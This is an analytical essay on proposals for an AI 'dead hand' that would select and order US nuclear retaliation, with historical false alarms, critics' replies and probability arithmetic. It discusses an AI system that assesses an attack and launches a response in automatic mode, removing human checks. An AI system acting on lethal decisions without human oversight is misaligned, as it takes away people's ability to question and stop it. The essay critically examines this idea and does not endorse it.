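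The United States also had command missiles: from the 1960s until 1991, the Air Force kept a few Minuteman missiles with radio transmitters in place of warheads, known as the Emergency Rocket Communications System. They would have broadcast a recorded order to the nuclear forces from high above the Earth. Crews still had to check the order and launch their own weapons, whereas the Soviet version could signal nuclear missiles directly.

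Britain relies on letters of last resort, which each prime minister writes by hand, one for each of the country's four missile submarines. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The contents are secret, but the choices are reportedly to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use the commander's own judgement, or to place the submarine under an ally's command. This lets a prime minister decide calmly, but without knowing anything about the attack.

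### Deciding whether to retaliate and deciding how

These arrangements determine whether retaliation happens and who may order it. Perimeter did not have to choose between responses. Blair describes a single massive salvo, and Korobushin said the Soviet military never planned selective strikes. Burr and Savranskaya report that other Soviet officers did consider proportionate replies to a limited attack, but doubted that a nuclear war would stay limited for long.

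The United States came closer to a graded response in October 1968. Its existing plan for an attack in which the president died or disappeared called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of who had attacked and even if they had used only conventional weapons. President Johnson approved a change that directed commanders towards a limited response against the country responsible. The new plan left officers to work out which country that was and how much force to use.

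Russia has partly automated attack assessment, which means judging whether an attack is under way, who launched it, how large it is and what it is aimed at. Ryabikhin writes that the early warning system raises its threat level automatically, while an operator can argue that the warning is an error. Designers planned a separate visual channel for operators but later removed it, reasoning that experts had written the algorithm, while operators were less well trained and subject to emotion. The warning system reports to leaders but does not choose a response. In 2024 the American strategists proposed that an AI should both assess an attack and select among graded responses, but no publicly known system does both.

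## What is the argument for letting AI choose the response?

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that a president should decide in peacetime how to respond to possible nuclear attacks, and that an AI system should then identify which of those responses fits an actual attack. Both men have designed Air Force courses on nuclear command and control. They proposed the idea in 2019 in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* and described a design for it in 2024 in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, both published in the online magazine War on the Rocks. Lowther (2019) replied to their critics between the two articles, in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*.

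### Six premises and a conclusion

Lowther and McGiffin do not number their premises, but their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. New weapons are shrinking the decision window, and the United States may soon be unable to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct its forces in time.
2. Deterrence depends on enemies believing that they cannot prevent American retaliation, whether by surprise or by cutting off the people who command the forces.
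3. A president who has only minutes, and who has never practised, is likely to choose badly.
4. The same president could choose well beforehand, with advisers present and no attack under way.
5. An AI system could recognise an attack and match it to one of these choices faster than people could, and accurately enough to trust.
6. Modernising the present command system would not save enough time, and the other remedies have serious drawbacks.

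The argument's conclusion is that the United States should build an AI system that matches an attack to the response the president has chosen for it and, if he has set the system to automatic, orders that response itself.

As part of this argument, Lowther and McGiffin complain that the president takes no part in the regular exercises of the command system, so a real attack would be his first practice, which they call "on-the-job training at its worst". This complaint does not depend on new weapons, and would be fair even if missiles took twice as long to arrive. It is a good reason for presidents to rehearse and to think about responses in advance, but it does not show that a machine should send the order.

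The 2019 article made only a cautious case for AI, predicting that it would ease the time pressure "to a small degree". It noted that a program cannot learn to handle nuclear war through repeated practice, as it can learn the board game Go. It listed AI as one of four options, alongside a stronger second-strike force, pre-emptive attack, and putting enemies under the same time pressure. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, nevertheless concluded that the article clearly favoured AI. Lowther protested that critics had turned the article into a straw man.

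By 2024 they had made their preference clear. They pointed to China's nuclear expansion, North Korea's growing arsenal, and Russia's suspension of its part in New START, a treaty that limited Russian and American forces. The American arsenal, meanwhile, had not grown. Their argument here is about deterrence, since these changes do not shorten missile flight times. As the balance of arsenals moves against the United States, they want a system that complicates an enemy's calculations.

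The political scientist Michael Horowitz told Field that a country with a secure second strike can absorb some loss of time, because it can always retaliate later. But Lowther, in his reply to the critics, fears that an attack could disable both the "thick line", the full peacetime command network, and the "thin line", the smaller set of links designed to survive, before the president has given an order. Submarines might then survive with nobody able to reach them. An AI system would need links too, so it would help only if it sent the order before the thin line failed, or if it had tougher links of its own, like Perimeter's command missiles.

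### Why this is a way to preserve flexible response

Lowther and McGiffin write of "pre-selected response options", not of flexible response. Their system would nevertheless preserve a flexible response, because it would keep several different answers available when the president has no time to choose among them. A simple formula shows this:

R = f(s)

Here s is the scenario the system judges to be happening, f is the president's list, which assigns a response to each scenario, and R is the resulting response.

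Under flexible response, the machine has to match each attack to the right response. A much simpler device would do for massive retaliation, which uses the same response for every major attack.

The authors also complain that Russia and China can move up and down the "escalation ladder" in ways the United States cannot. The strategist Herman Kahn used this phrase for the steps between a minor dispute and all-out war. The complaint makes sense only if they want the United States to have graded responses too.

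### How the 2024 design would work

The design borrows from the Rational Behavior Model, which the Naval Postgraduate School developed for autonomous naval vessels. In that model, AI helps interpret sensor data, while people work out in advance the scenarios and the decision for each one.

For nuclear weapons, this planning would take place at a peacetime conference after the president's election. He would go through possible first strikes with his advisers and pick a response to each, and staff would enter his choices into the system. Suppose he considered the three attacks in this table, which is invented:

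| Attack | What the sensors would show | Response the president picks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning shot | 1 warhead exploding over the open Pacific | Non-nuclear strike on the base that launched it |
| Attack on the leadership | 4 warheads heading for Washington and command posts | 4 nuclear strikes on military headquarters |
| Disarming strike | 300 warheads heading for silos and bomber bases | Several hundred nuclear strikes on the attacker's remaining forces |

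In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster than the present one. Once the emergency conference began, it would also show the president the option closest to what he had decided in peacetime. If 300 warheads were heading for the silos and bomber bases, he would see the third response in the table, and he could accept it, choose another or wait. Lowther and McGiffin think this would help him avoid the bad decisions people make under stress. But staff would still have to reach him and his advisers, which takes five of the 30 minutes in Blair's timetable for an attack by land-based missiles.

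In automatic mode, the system would detect the weapons, find the closest scenario and authorise the response. By Blair's figures, this could remove the 13 minutes needed for the call, the briefing and the president's deliberation. The system could also act earlier in an attack than Perimeter because, as Field notes, it would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion.

The president could switch the system from manual to automatic during a nuclear crisis and tell the enemy that it would now answer any strike on the United States. Lowther and McGiffin hope that the announcement would encourage restraint and help both sides de-escalate. Horowitz and colleagues had already suggested in 2019 that a state might see an explicit threat of automated retaliation as useful for managing escalation. The president would probably have hours or days to decide whether to switch. Lowther and McGiffin do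 not say whether he could stop a response that the system had already authorised.

A real attack is unlikely to match any scenario on the list exactly, so the AI would have to pick the "closest" one. Suppose that 40 warheads are heading for the silos. If closeness is measured by subtraction, the closest scenario is the four-warhead attack on the leadership, because 40 is 36 more than 4 but 260 fewer than 300. If it is measured by ratio, the closest is the 300-warhead disarming strike, because 40 is ten times 4, while 300 is only seven and a half times 40. Comparing the targets also points to the disarming strike. The first rule leads to four nuclear strikes and the other two lead to several hundred. Someone has to choose the rule, and that choice could matter as much as anything the president decided at the conference.

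A longer list would leave smaller gaps, and Lowther and McGiffin call for a comprehensive set of scenarios. But a list that distinguished four possible attackers, five sizes of attack, four kinds of target and three stages of a crisis would have 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 240 entries. At ten minutes each, the president would need 40 hours to choose a response for every entry. Lowther and McGiffin concede that it may seem implausible for a president to agree to choose in advance, but they say nobody can know because there is no experience with the idea.

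### Does the AI make the decision?

In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin wrote that the system would "determine the response based on its own assessment" of the attack, and that this made it far more than a dead man's switch. In 2024 they said their approach "avoids giving artificial intelligence decision-making authority". But in both designs the president approves the options beforehand, and the machine can then assess the attack, pick an option and set it in motion.

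The 2024 description is accurate about the list of responses, which the president alone writes, but the 2019 wording better describes how a response is chosen from it. In the example of the 40 warheads, the machine's judgement of which scenario is closest determines whether there are four nuclear strikes or several hundred, which is a decision in the ordinary sense of the word. On a British submarine, a human commander opens a single letter of last resort. Under the American proposal, the president would in effect write many letters and a machine would pick which one to open.

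The safeguards in the 2024 design also conflict with its purpose. Several different algorithms would perform each function, and a human would have to step in if their results differed. This works in manual mode, where people are already on the call. But automatic mode is most useful when the president is dead, out of reach, or has half a minute to decide. If the system then waits for a human, retaliation is no longer assured, and an enemy could try to block it by confusing the sensors. If the system acts despite the disagreement, it bypasses the safeguard. If an officer decides in the president's place, the United States would have returned to pre-delegation.

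Waiting would be the safest of these options, and the country could wait if its submarines and command links survived. But in that case it would not have needed a machine to respond within minutes.

### O'Brien's reply

The weapons analyst Luke O'Brien, in *Whither Skynet?* (2019), rejected both the proposal and its account of the threat. He argued that a glide vehicle takes longer than a ballistic missile to cover a long distance, which gives bombers more time to take off and the president more time to move to safety. The president might not know where the weapons would land, but he would probably know how many were coming and could judge the scale of the attack from that. Another new Russian weapon, the nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon, threatens ports and coastal cities but could hardly reach Strategic Command in Nebraska.

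O'Brien accepted that submarine-launched cruise missiles could threaten Washington, but said they had been able to do so for decades. This is a good reply to the claim that the danger is new, but it does less to address the danger itself.

O'Brien objected to the remedy because he doubted that an automated system could distinguish a real picture of events from a false one. To control escalation, leaders need to know what the enemy is doing, what state their own forces are in and how much damage their country has suffered. The positions of the pieces in Go are never in doubt, but in a conflict the enemy has reasons to feed false data to American sensors before fighting starts and to attack the sensors and communications once it does. O'Brien admitted that humans would struggle too, but if engineers made the system tolerant enough to ignore such problems, he saw no reason to expect it to do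 better than the people it replaced.

O'Brien still wanted AI to help analysts. In 1962, for example, American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, American military leaders were planning to bomb and invade Cuba, and software that linked the photographs sooner could have warned them that nuclear warheads were probably already there. O'Brien concluded that AI should be a decision aid and that a human, who can be accountable, should decide.

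Lowther answered that sceptics expect AI to be perfect but do not expect this of humans, who make mistakes because of stress, bias and groupthink. He wrote that the United States has avoided nuclear disasters through layers of protection, and that AI would need layers too. He is right that AI's errors should be compared with human ones. But some of today's layers are people who can question a warning or an order, and automatic mode would remove at least some of them.

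### AI that advises the president

Others want AI to help with nuclear decisions without letting it choose the response to an attack. Christopher Ford (2026), a former senior State Department official for arms control, suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that AI could give the president more options. He believes that the range of prepared plans is quite limited. A president who wanted to spare some targets and add others would have little time to get a new plan. An AI tool might draw one up and estimate its military effect and the harm to civilians. Ford concedes that a team of experts with days to work might advise the president better, but a president facing incoming missiles will not have such a team or that much time.

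This would do more for flexible response than a fixed list, because the president could get a plan for an attack nobody had foreseen, such as the 40 warheads. But he would have more to consider in the same amount of time. Ford also warns that overwhelmed people may approve whatever the machine suggests.

Ford doubts that anyone can automate the management of escalation, because it depends on the fears, ambitions and moral judgements of leaders on both sides. He sees a possible exception once all-out nuclear war has begun. The task would then be "damage limitation", which means destroying the enemy's remaining nuclear weapons as quickly as possible. He considers this mainly a mechanical problem, and compares it to the defensive gun that a ship's crew switches to automatic when missiles are approaching. A graded response has already failed by that stage, whereas Lowther and McGiffin would use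 automatic mode earlier, when the wrong response could still turn a limited attack into an all-out war.

Peters (2026) makes a narrower proposal in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He wants military planners to use AI to estimate how an enemy would react to American strikes. In his invented example, the United States destroys a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 percent chance that China launches large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance that it does nothing, a 10 percent chance that it uses a nuclear weapon on the base in Guam, and a 2 percent chance that it uses one on Hawaii.

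Peters writes that if AI can predict an adversary's reactions to a strike better than humans can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. Commanders would treat the AI's estimate as a "single input", and humans would choose the course of action and the targets. In his example, the estimate adds up to a 12 percent chance of a nuclear reply, and a president would still have to judge whether destroying the base is worth that risk. His percentages are only illustrations and do not show that any model can predict reactions better than humans. His proposal is also meant for planning during a war, which usually allows more time than a missile warning does.

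### War games in which players asked for automation

Some evidence suggests that leaders who feared losing control of their forces would find automation attractive. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed country in conflict with an equally strong neighbour. The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. The first had a cyberweapon that could cut the enemy's nuclear command links, and the second learned that the enemy had such a weapon. Both conditions applied to the third group and neither to the fourth. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

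Fear of losing command did not lead the teams to strike first. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and the 9 percent that did in the second all had the cyberweapon. But many teams planned to get around the weakness in their own command links by pre-delegating nuclear use or automating it. One team wrote that it would "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Some wanted the enemy to know about these plans, much as Lowther and McGiffin want the president to announce the switch to automatic mode. One team planned to announce that every nuclear site had authority to retaliate if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

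In *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, Andersen describes the players as former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers. The full group was more mixed. Of all players, 56 percent were senior professionals and 18 percent were students or early in their careers, while about 16 percent reported nuclear expertise. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed the game, told Andersen that players rarely explained how the automation would work. She worries that leaders will use AI to reduce uncertainty without understanding "the uncertainty of the algorithms themselves".

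The games support Lowther's concern about losing command more than his claim about shrinking time. The two scenarios together took about three hours, so the teams had time to discuss their plans, and they automated because of a cyberattack, not a missile minutes away. Schneider and colleagues also made the cyber threat more severe than they thought likely. The players improvised their nuclear plans during a crisis, whereas Lowther and McGiffin's peacetime conference would let a president choose his responses more calmly. But he would still have to decide during a crisis whether to switch to automatic mode, perhaps with the same fear of losing command.

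## Could such a system tell a real attack from a false alarm?

Lowther and McGiffin's proposal depends on an AI system that can recognise an attack accurately enough to trust. Machine learning could probably sort warning data faster than people and might prevent some kinds of false alarm. But real nuclear attacks are so rare that most alarms would still be false unless serious errors became far less frequent than they have been.

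### How satellites and radars produce a warning

When a satellite detected a rocket's heat, the Cold War warning system compared it with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet launches, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Other events in the atmosphere and on the ground can give off similar light. Making the system more sensitive overwhelms the crews with irrelevant data, but with less sensitivity it may miss a missile.

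Radars detect a solid object in flight, whether or not it is hot. The American radars in Greenland, Alaska and Britain could give about 15 minutes of warning, compared with perhaps 27 for satellites, according to *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a formerly secret official history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues. The radars could also estimate how many warheads were coming, and where and when they would land.

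Dual phenomenology, the rule that both satellites and radars must confirm an attack, works because few things fool both. Sunlight on a cloud may look like a rocket flame to a satellite, but it does not return a radar echo like a warhead's. Suppose the satellites wrongly report an attack once in 10 years, and the radars have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting one during the same half hour. If the errors are independent, both will report the same false attack only about once in 10,000 years.

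Waiting for radar confirmation under this rule uses up time that automation is supposed to save. Requiring both kinds of sensor to agree also makes it easier to miss an attack. If each kind has a 90 percent chance of detecting one, the chance that both do is only 81 percent. In *Bolt Out of the Blue*, published in War on the Rocks, Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley describe this problem in the American sensors that detect nuclear explosions, and report that insiders call it "the silent sensor syndrome".

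Those explosion sensors can also confirm a missile warning. A nuclear flash at the end of a missile's infrared track is much better evidence of a nuclear attack than the track alone, but that evidence comes only after the first warhead has exploded.

### What machine learning could improve

Crews already sort large numbers of harmless detections. Hart and Goldwater report that in 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine "missile display conferences", calls at which duty officers evaluate sensor data, and another 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. When the commander of NORAD thinks a threat is possible, more senior officers join a "threat assessment conference". Four of these took place in the same 18 months. The last step is a "missile attack conference", which includes the president, and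 nobody had ever called one.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could help. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the signatures of past ones, or find odd patterns in the data that point to a broken sensor. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for a system that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Combining the data could help because a faint infrared signal may be much stronger evidence of a missile when there is also a faint radar track.

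Better sorting might have prevented one of the four threat assessment conferences. On 3 October 1979, a radar wrongly identified a rocket body in a decaying orbit as a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that a phone call woke William Odom, a White House military assistant, who wondered how to use the "four or five minutes" that seemed to remain.

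Better missile detection would have helped less with the conference of 15 March 1980. The Soviet Union had fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the projected path of one looked unusual. Even a perfect detector would have reported these launches, because they were real. To see that they were not an attack, someone had to judge what the Soviet Union was doing. Agahi doubts that AI would understand enough of the political and military context to make such judgements.

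### Errors inside the computers

The other two conferences followed failures in NORAD's own computers, when no sensor had detected anything. On 9 November 1979, screens at several command posts showed a massive Soviet strike. Forden recounts in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that at least ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the latter without the president aboard. Within minutes, officers checked the raw satellite data and the radars, found no sign of an attack and cancelled the alert.

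Forden attributes the alarm to a training tape put into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) gives a more complicated explanation, in which software simulating an attack passed from a test into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD then built a separate site for testing software, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

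An AI that judged attacks by their pattern would probably have made the same mistake, because programmers had designed the test data to look like a Soviet attack. An AI that read the sensors directly would have been safer, provided no test data could reach it by the same route.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and silo missiles, showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Hart and Goldwater report that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had reported no missiles, and the numbers followed no logical pattern and differed between command posts.

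The cause was a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to test the lines, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and the chip randomly changed some zeros to twos. NORAD could not see the error because it had no display of its outgoing messages. Three days later it ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack appeared again. NORAD then took the missile numbers out of the test message and added an ordinary software check, which did not need AI, to confirm that outgoing messages matched the original data.

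One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard by telephone in the middle of the night that 250 missiles were on their way, and then that there were 2,200. He learned in a third call, one minute before he meant to call the president, that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980. The nighttime calls fit June better, since Forden places the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m.

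### Real signals that looked like an attack

Sensors can also detect something real that people or computers then misinterpret. On 5 October 1960, days after the American warning radar in Greenland began operating, it picked up echoes from the rising moon. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) reports that NORAD received a warning of a massive Soviet attack with a stated certainty of 99.9 percent. Some accounts describe panic and others a calm check of the system. Wainstein and colleagues support the calmer version, reporting that the system had predicted no points of impact and that both NORAD and Strategic Air Command treated the alarm as false. Engineers later filtered out the moon's echoes.

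Wright stresses that the designers had never considered the moon, so the 99.9 percent figure could account only for the sources of error they had thought of. A machine-learning system may give an equally misleading figure when it encounters something absent from its training data. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that such a system's reasoning is opaque, so its operators could not be certain that its assessment was correct.

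Soviet engineers had planned for misleading reflections. Their satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. But shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected an unusual amount of sunlight towards the satellite. The system registered the reflections as five missiles. A program meant to filter them out failed, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster.

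Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker monitoring the satellites, decided in less than five minutes that the report was false. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* calls his decision largely a guess and adds that an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. According to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*, he mainly reasoned that the United States would start a war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, although it could not have detected real missiles until some minutes later.

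Petrov's main reason for doubting the warning, that it showed only five missiles, would be much less useful to a system designed to preserve flexible response. The president's list would include replies to small attacks, so the system could not dismiss a warning just because it showed few missiles. The same reasoning could also have failed Petrov if the clouds had produced hundreds of false launches. Forden notes that the Soviet Union might then have fired its missiles by mistake. The Soviet Union apparently responded to the incident by adding satellites in another orbit, which gave it a second angle on the missile fields.

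On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket to study the northern lights, having given notice beforehand. To Russian radar crews it resembled an American submarine missile sent to blind their radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president with his military advisers, for the first time. Forden is fairly confident that the briefcase showed him no massive attack, because Russian satellites still watched the American missile fields around the clock. The radar had detected a real rocket, and the satellites provided the evidence that it was not part of a larger attack.

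### How likely is an alarm to be real?

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how often attacks happen as well as on how good the system is:

P = (A × D) / (A × D + F)

Here A is the number of attacks per year, D is the chance that the system detects an attack, and F is the number of serious false alarms per year, meaning those convincing enough to set off an automatic response. Suppose there is one attack every 1,000 years, the system detects every attack, and it gives one serious false alarm every 10 years. Then P = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1), or about 1 percent. The table shows how P changes if false alarms become rarer.

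| One serious false alarm per | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 1% |
| 100 years | 9% |
| 1,000 years | 50% |
| 10,000 years | 91% |
| 100,000 years | 99% |

These inputs are illustrative. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so nobody knows the true rate of attacks. If they came once in 100 years, the figure in the first row would rise from 1 to 9 percent. But one false alarm per 10 years is low compared with the record of 1979 and 1980. If all four threat assessment conferences had counted as alarms, the chance that a given one was real would have been about 0.04 percent.

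Dual phenomenology is the most promising way to reach the false-alarm rates in the lower rows. In the earlier example, it cut false alarms from one in 10 years to one in 10,000 years, which would make an alarm 91 percent likely to be real. But this works only if the two kinds of sensor data have independent errors. The failures of 1979 and 1980 occurred in computers that handled data from both satellites and radars, so they could have shown a false satellite detection and a matching false radar track. An AI that combined all the data would create another point where one error could affect everything. Using several AI programs would help only if they did not share the same flaw, as they might if they had learned from the same simulated attacks.

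### How certain is certain enough?

Whether 91 percent is enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the chance that the attack is real, C_F the loss from launching on a false alarm, and C_M the loss from holding fire in a real attack. Launching has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C_F, and holding fire has an expected loss of p × C_M. Launching is the better choice only if p is higher than

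p* = C_F / (C_F + C_M)

The threshold p* is 50 percent if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 99 percent if launching on a false alarm is 99 times worse than holding fire during a real attack. If an alarm is only 1 percent likely to be real, launching would make sense only if holding fire during a real attack were about a hundred times worse than starting a nuclear war by mistake.

C_M, the loss from holding fire, is easy to overestimate. Deaths caused by warheads already in flight do not count towards it, because launching does not stop them. The loss includes the silo missiles that the attack destroys and whatever those missiles could have achieved. It is small if the country can still retaliate later, and larger in the case that most worries Lowther, where the attack would end all chance of retaliation.

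The threshold also depends on the response. A mistaken non-nuclear strike on one base would do far less harm than several hundred mistaken nuclear strikes, so with C_M unchanged, the smaller strike would require less certainty. A system with graded responses would need a threshold for each one, and someone would have to choose them in advance.

### Warnings during a crisis

A defender of automatic mode could object that these calculations use the average risk over centuries, whereas the president would switch the system on only in a nuclear crisis, when an attack is much more likely. That would make any alarm much more likely to be real. If a ten-day crisis carried a 1 percent chance of attack, and serious false alarms happened once every 10 years on average, the chance of a false alarm in those ten days would be about 0.3 percent, so an alarm would be about 78 percent likely to be real.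 That would still be too low to justify launching if a mistaken launch were four times as bad as holding fire during a real attack, because the threshold would then be 80 percent.

However, false alarms are also more likely in a crisis. Countries move their forces, hold exercises and may interfere with each other's sensors, which produces more ambiguous signals. If serious false alarms became ten times as frequent, the 78 percent would fall to 27 percent.

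Tension also affects how people interpret a signal. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that low tension in November 1979 made officers sceptical from the start, though the National Security Archive describes relations with Moscow as already strained. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom the Archive cites, argues that officials might have launched bombers or worse if the false alerts had come during a serious confrontation or alongside a Soviet missile test. Petrov's alarm came at a tense time. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) mentions American plans to station new missiles in Europe. A computer would not panic, but if it were programmed to treat an attack as more likely during a crisis, it would give more weight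 to false signals as well as real ones.

Some false signals may be deliberate. Wainstein and colleagues acknowledged that an enemy could deceive the American warning radars, but thought the interference might itself reveal a coming attack. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, from the German research institute bidt, raises the same concern about false data as O'Brien and adds that attackers could impersonate senior officers on an emergency call. A country would rarely want to provoke a nuclear strike on itself, but a third party might want two rivals to fight.

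Deception can also hide a real attack. Nuño and Standley, in War on the Rocks, fear that an enemy could stage repeated false alarms until crews became reluctant to report an emergency, or persuade them that a nuclear explosion was a meteorite. After the chip failure, Hart and Goldwater similarly asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. An automatic system would have the same weakness if it became more cautious after each false alarm, but it would be easier to trigger if it did not.

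The rate of past accidents is a poor guide to the risk of deception, because accidents happen at random while a deceiver can choose when to act. A deceiver could also try to mislead satellites and radars together, so their errors would no longer be independent. If the president had just announced the switch to automatic mode, as Lowther and McGiffin suggest, a third party that wanted a war would know when to attempt the deception.

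## Could it work out who attacked, how heavily and why?

An automated system could probably work out how many missiles it had detected and roughly where they would land. It would have much more trouble working out why an enemy had fired them, and a flexible response depends on the reason. This is a problem of inferential validity, which is whether the evidence supports the system's conclusion about an attack, including in conditions absent from its training and testing.

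To match an attack to one of the president's scenarios, the system would have to draw a chain of conclusions:

| Conclusion | What the sensors show | What the system must assume |
|---|---|---|
| A missile has taken off | A rocket's heat, then a radar track | Nothing else produced the same signals |
| It is part of an attack | A course towards American territory | It is not a test, a space launch or an accident |
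| A particular country fired it | The launch point, perhaps the missile type | That country's leaders gave the order |
| The attack has a certain size and certain targets | The number of tracks and the predicted impact points | The sensors have missed nothing |
| The warheads are nuclear, with a certain power | Nothing before impact | The enemy has loaded the missile in the usual way |
| The attacker has a certain aim | Nothing directly | The attacker's reasoning |

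The Strategic Command manual that Hayes analysed requires American warning crews to report the "who, what, when, and where" of an event, but not why it happened. Hayes criticises the manual for repeatedly calling for "unambiguous" information, which he thinks is seldom available in real conditions.

### Who fired it?

A launch from a Russian missile field is fairly easy to attribute, because satellites can locate it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Is ‘A House of Dynamite’ Realistic?* (2025), a commentary on a film about a missile of unknown origin, says that officials would know the origin at once if the radars were working. NTI's *Breaking Down A HOUSE OF DYNAMITE* warns, however, that cyber and other new technologies could conceal the origin. Even correctly locating the launch does not show whether the government ordered it or a crew fired by mistake.

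Submarine launches are harder to attribute because they come from the open sea. The missile type may help, but it doesn't always identify the country. Long (2018), in *Discrimination Details Matter*, points out that the American and British navies draw their Trident missiles from a common pool, so the two countries' launches look identical to a warning system. An enemy could guess that a Trident from the Pacific was American, but would have little evidence either way if it came from the Atlantic. An American system could tell Russian and Chinese launches apart more easily if it recognised the missile type, because the two countries build different submarine missiles.

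### How many warheads, and what kind?

Early in a missile's flight, computers can project only a fan of possible courses. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that the fan for one missile in the Soviet exercise of March 1980 included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Five minutes later, officers had established that it would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. A president with half a minute to decide would have had to choose before officers knew where the missile would land.

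Radars can count the warheads only after they separate from the missile, and the count is a minimum because the sensors may miss stealthy cruise missiles. Radars also cannot detect what is inside a warhead. In 2018 the Trump administration planned to put low-yield warheads on some Trident missiles, while others carried up to eight much larger ones. *The Discrimination Problem* (Narang, 2018) calculated that a single Trident might then deliver from 20 kilotons, about the power of the Hiroshima bomb, to 3.6 megatons. Narang argued that an enemy who detected one would have to assume the worst, and that the United States would do the same if a Russian submarine fired a missile at it.

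If Narang is right, firing one low-yield warhead could start the all-out war that a limited strike is meant to avoid. Long did not think the danger had grown. Britain had had low-yield Trident warheads for decades, and Russia knew from New START inspections roughly how many warheads each American missile carried, probably five or fewer. Long added that if Russia had just used a nuclear weapon in a limited way, it would probably interpret a single Trident as a limited reply.

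Events have since weakened part of Long's case. The United States fielded the new warhead by February 2020, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Strengthening Deterrence and Reducing Nuclear Risks*. GIS Reports' *Nuclear deterrence after arms control collapse* dates the end of New START to 4 February 2026, so a system could no longer rely on new inspections under the treaty. His argument about the course of the war still holds, but a system with data only on missile tracks could not apply it.

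An incoming missile may not be nuclear. China's DF-26, which can fly more than 2,500 kilometres, carries either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that a country under attack might not know which until the warhead exploded. The physicist Theodore Postol raised a similar concern about American plans for conventional missiles on submarines, which he said Russia could mistake for the start of a nuclear war (Satellite Today, 2006).

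### One missile, two readings

Evidence can fit more than one explanation equally well. This happened in the 1991 Gulf War, when American and allied aircraft flew about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. According to an official survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019), aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, but most or all of the objects they hit now appear to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other things that looked similar on infrared and radar.

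An attacker's aim is harder to identify than a truck, because missiles fired for different reasons could follow the same path. Lawfare lists five reasons why a great power might prepare to use nuclear weapons first, including making up for weaker conventional forces and reversing battlefield losses that have caused unrest at home.

Suppose that NATO and Russia are fighting a conventional war, and that NATO has bombed a Russian air base. A Russian submarine then fires one missile, and radar shows one warhead heading for Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. There are at least two ways to read this:

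- **A limited reply.** Moscow is answering the attack on its base by striking an American one, and wants the fighting to stop there. The United States should hold back or keep its reply small, because a large strike would start an all-out nuclear war.
- **The start of a disarming attack.** Offutt houses the headquarters of Strategic Command. Moscow wants to disrupt American orders before hundreds more missiles arrive. If the United States wants to use its silo missiles, it should send the order at once, while its communications still work.

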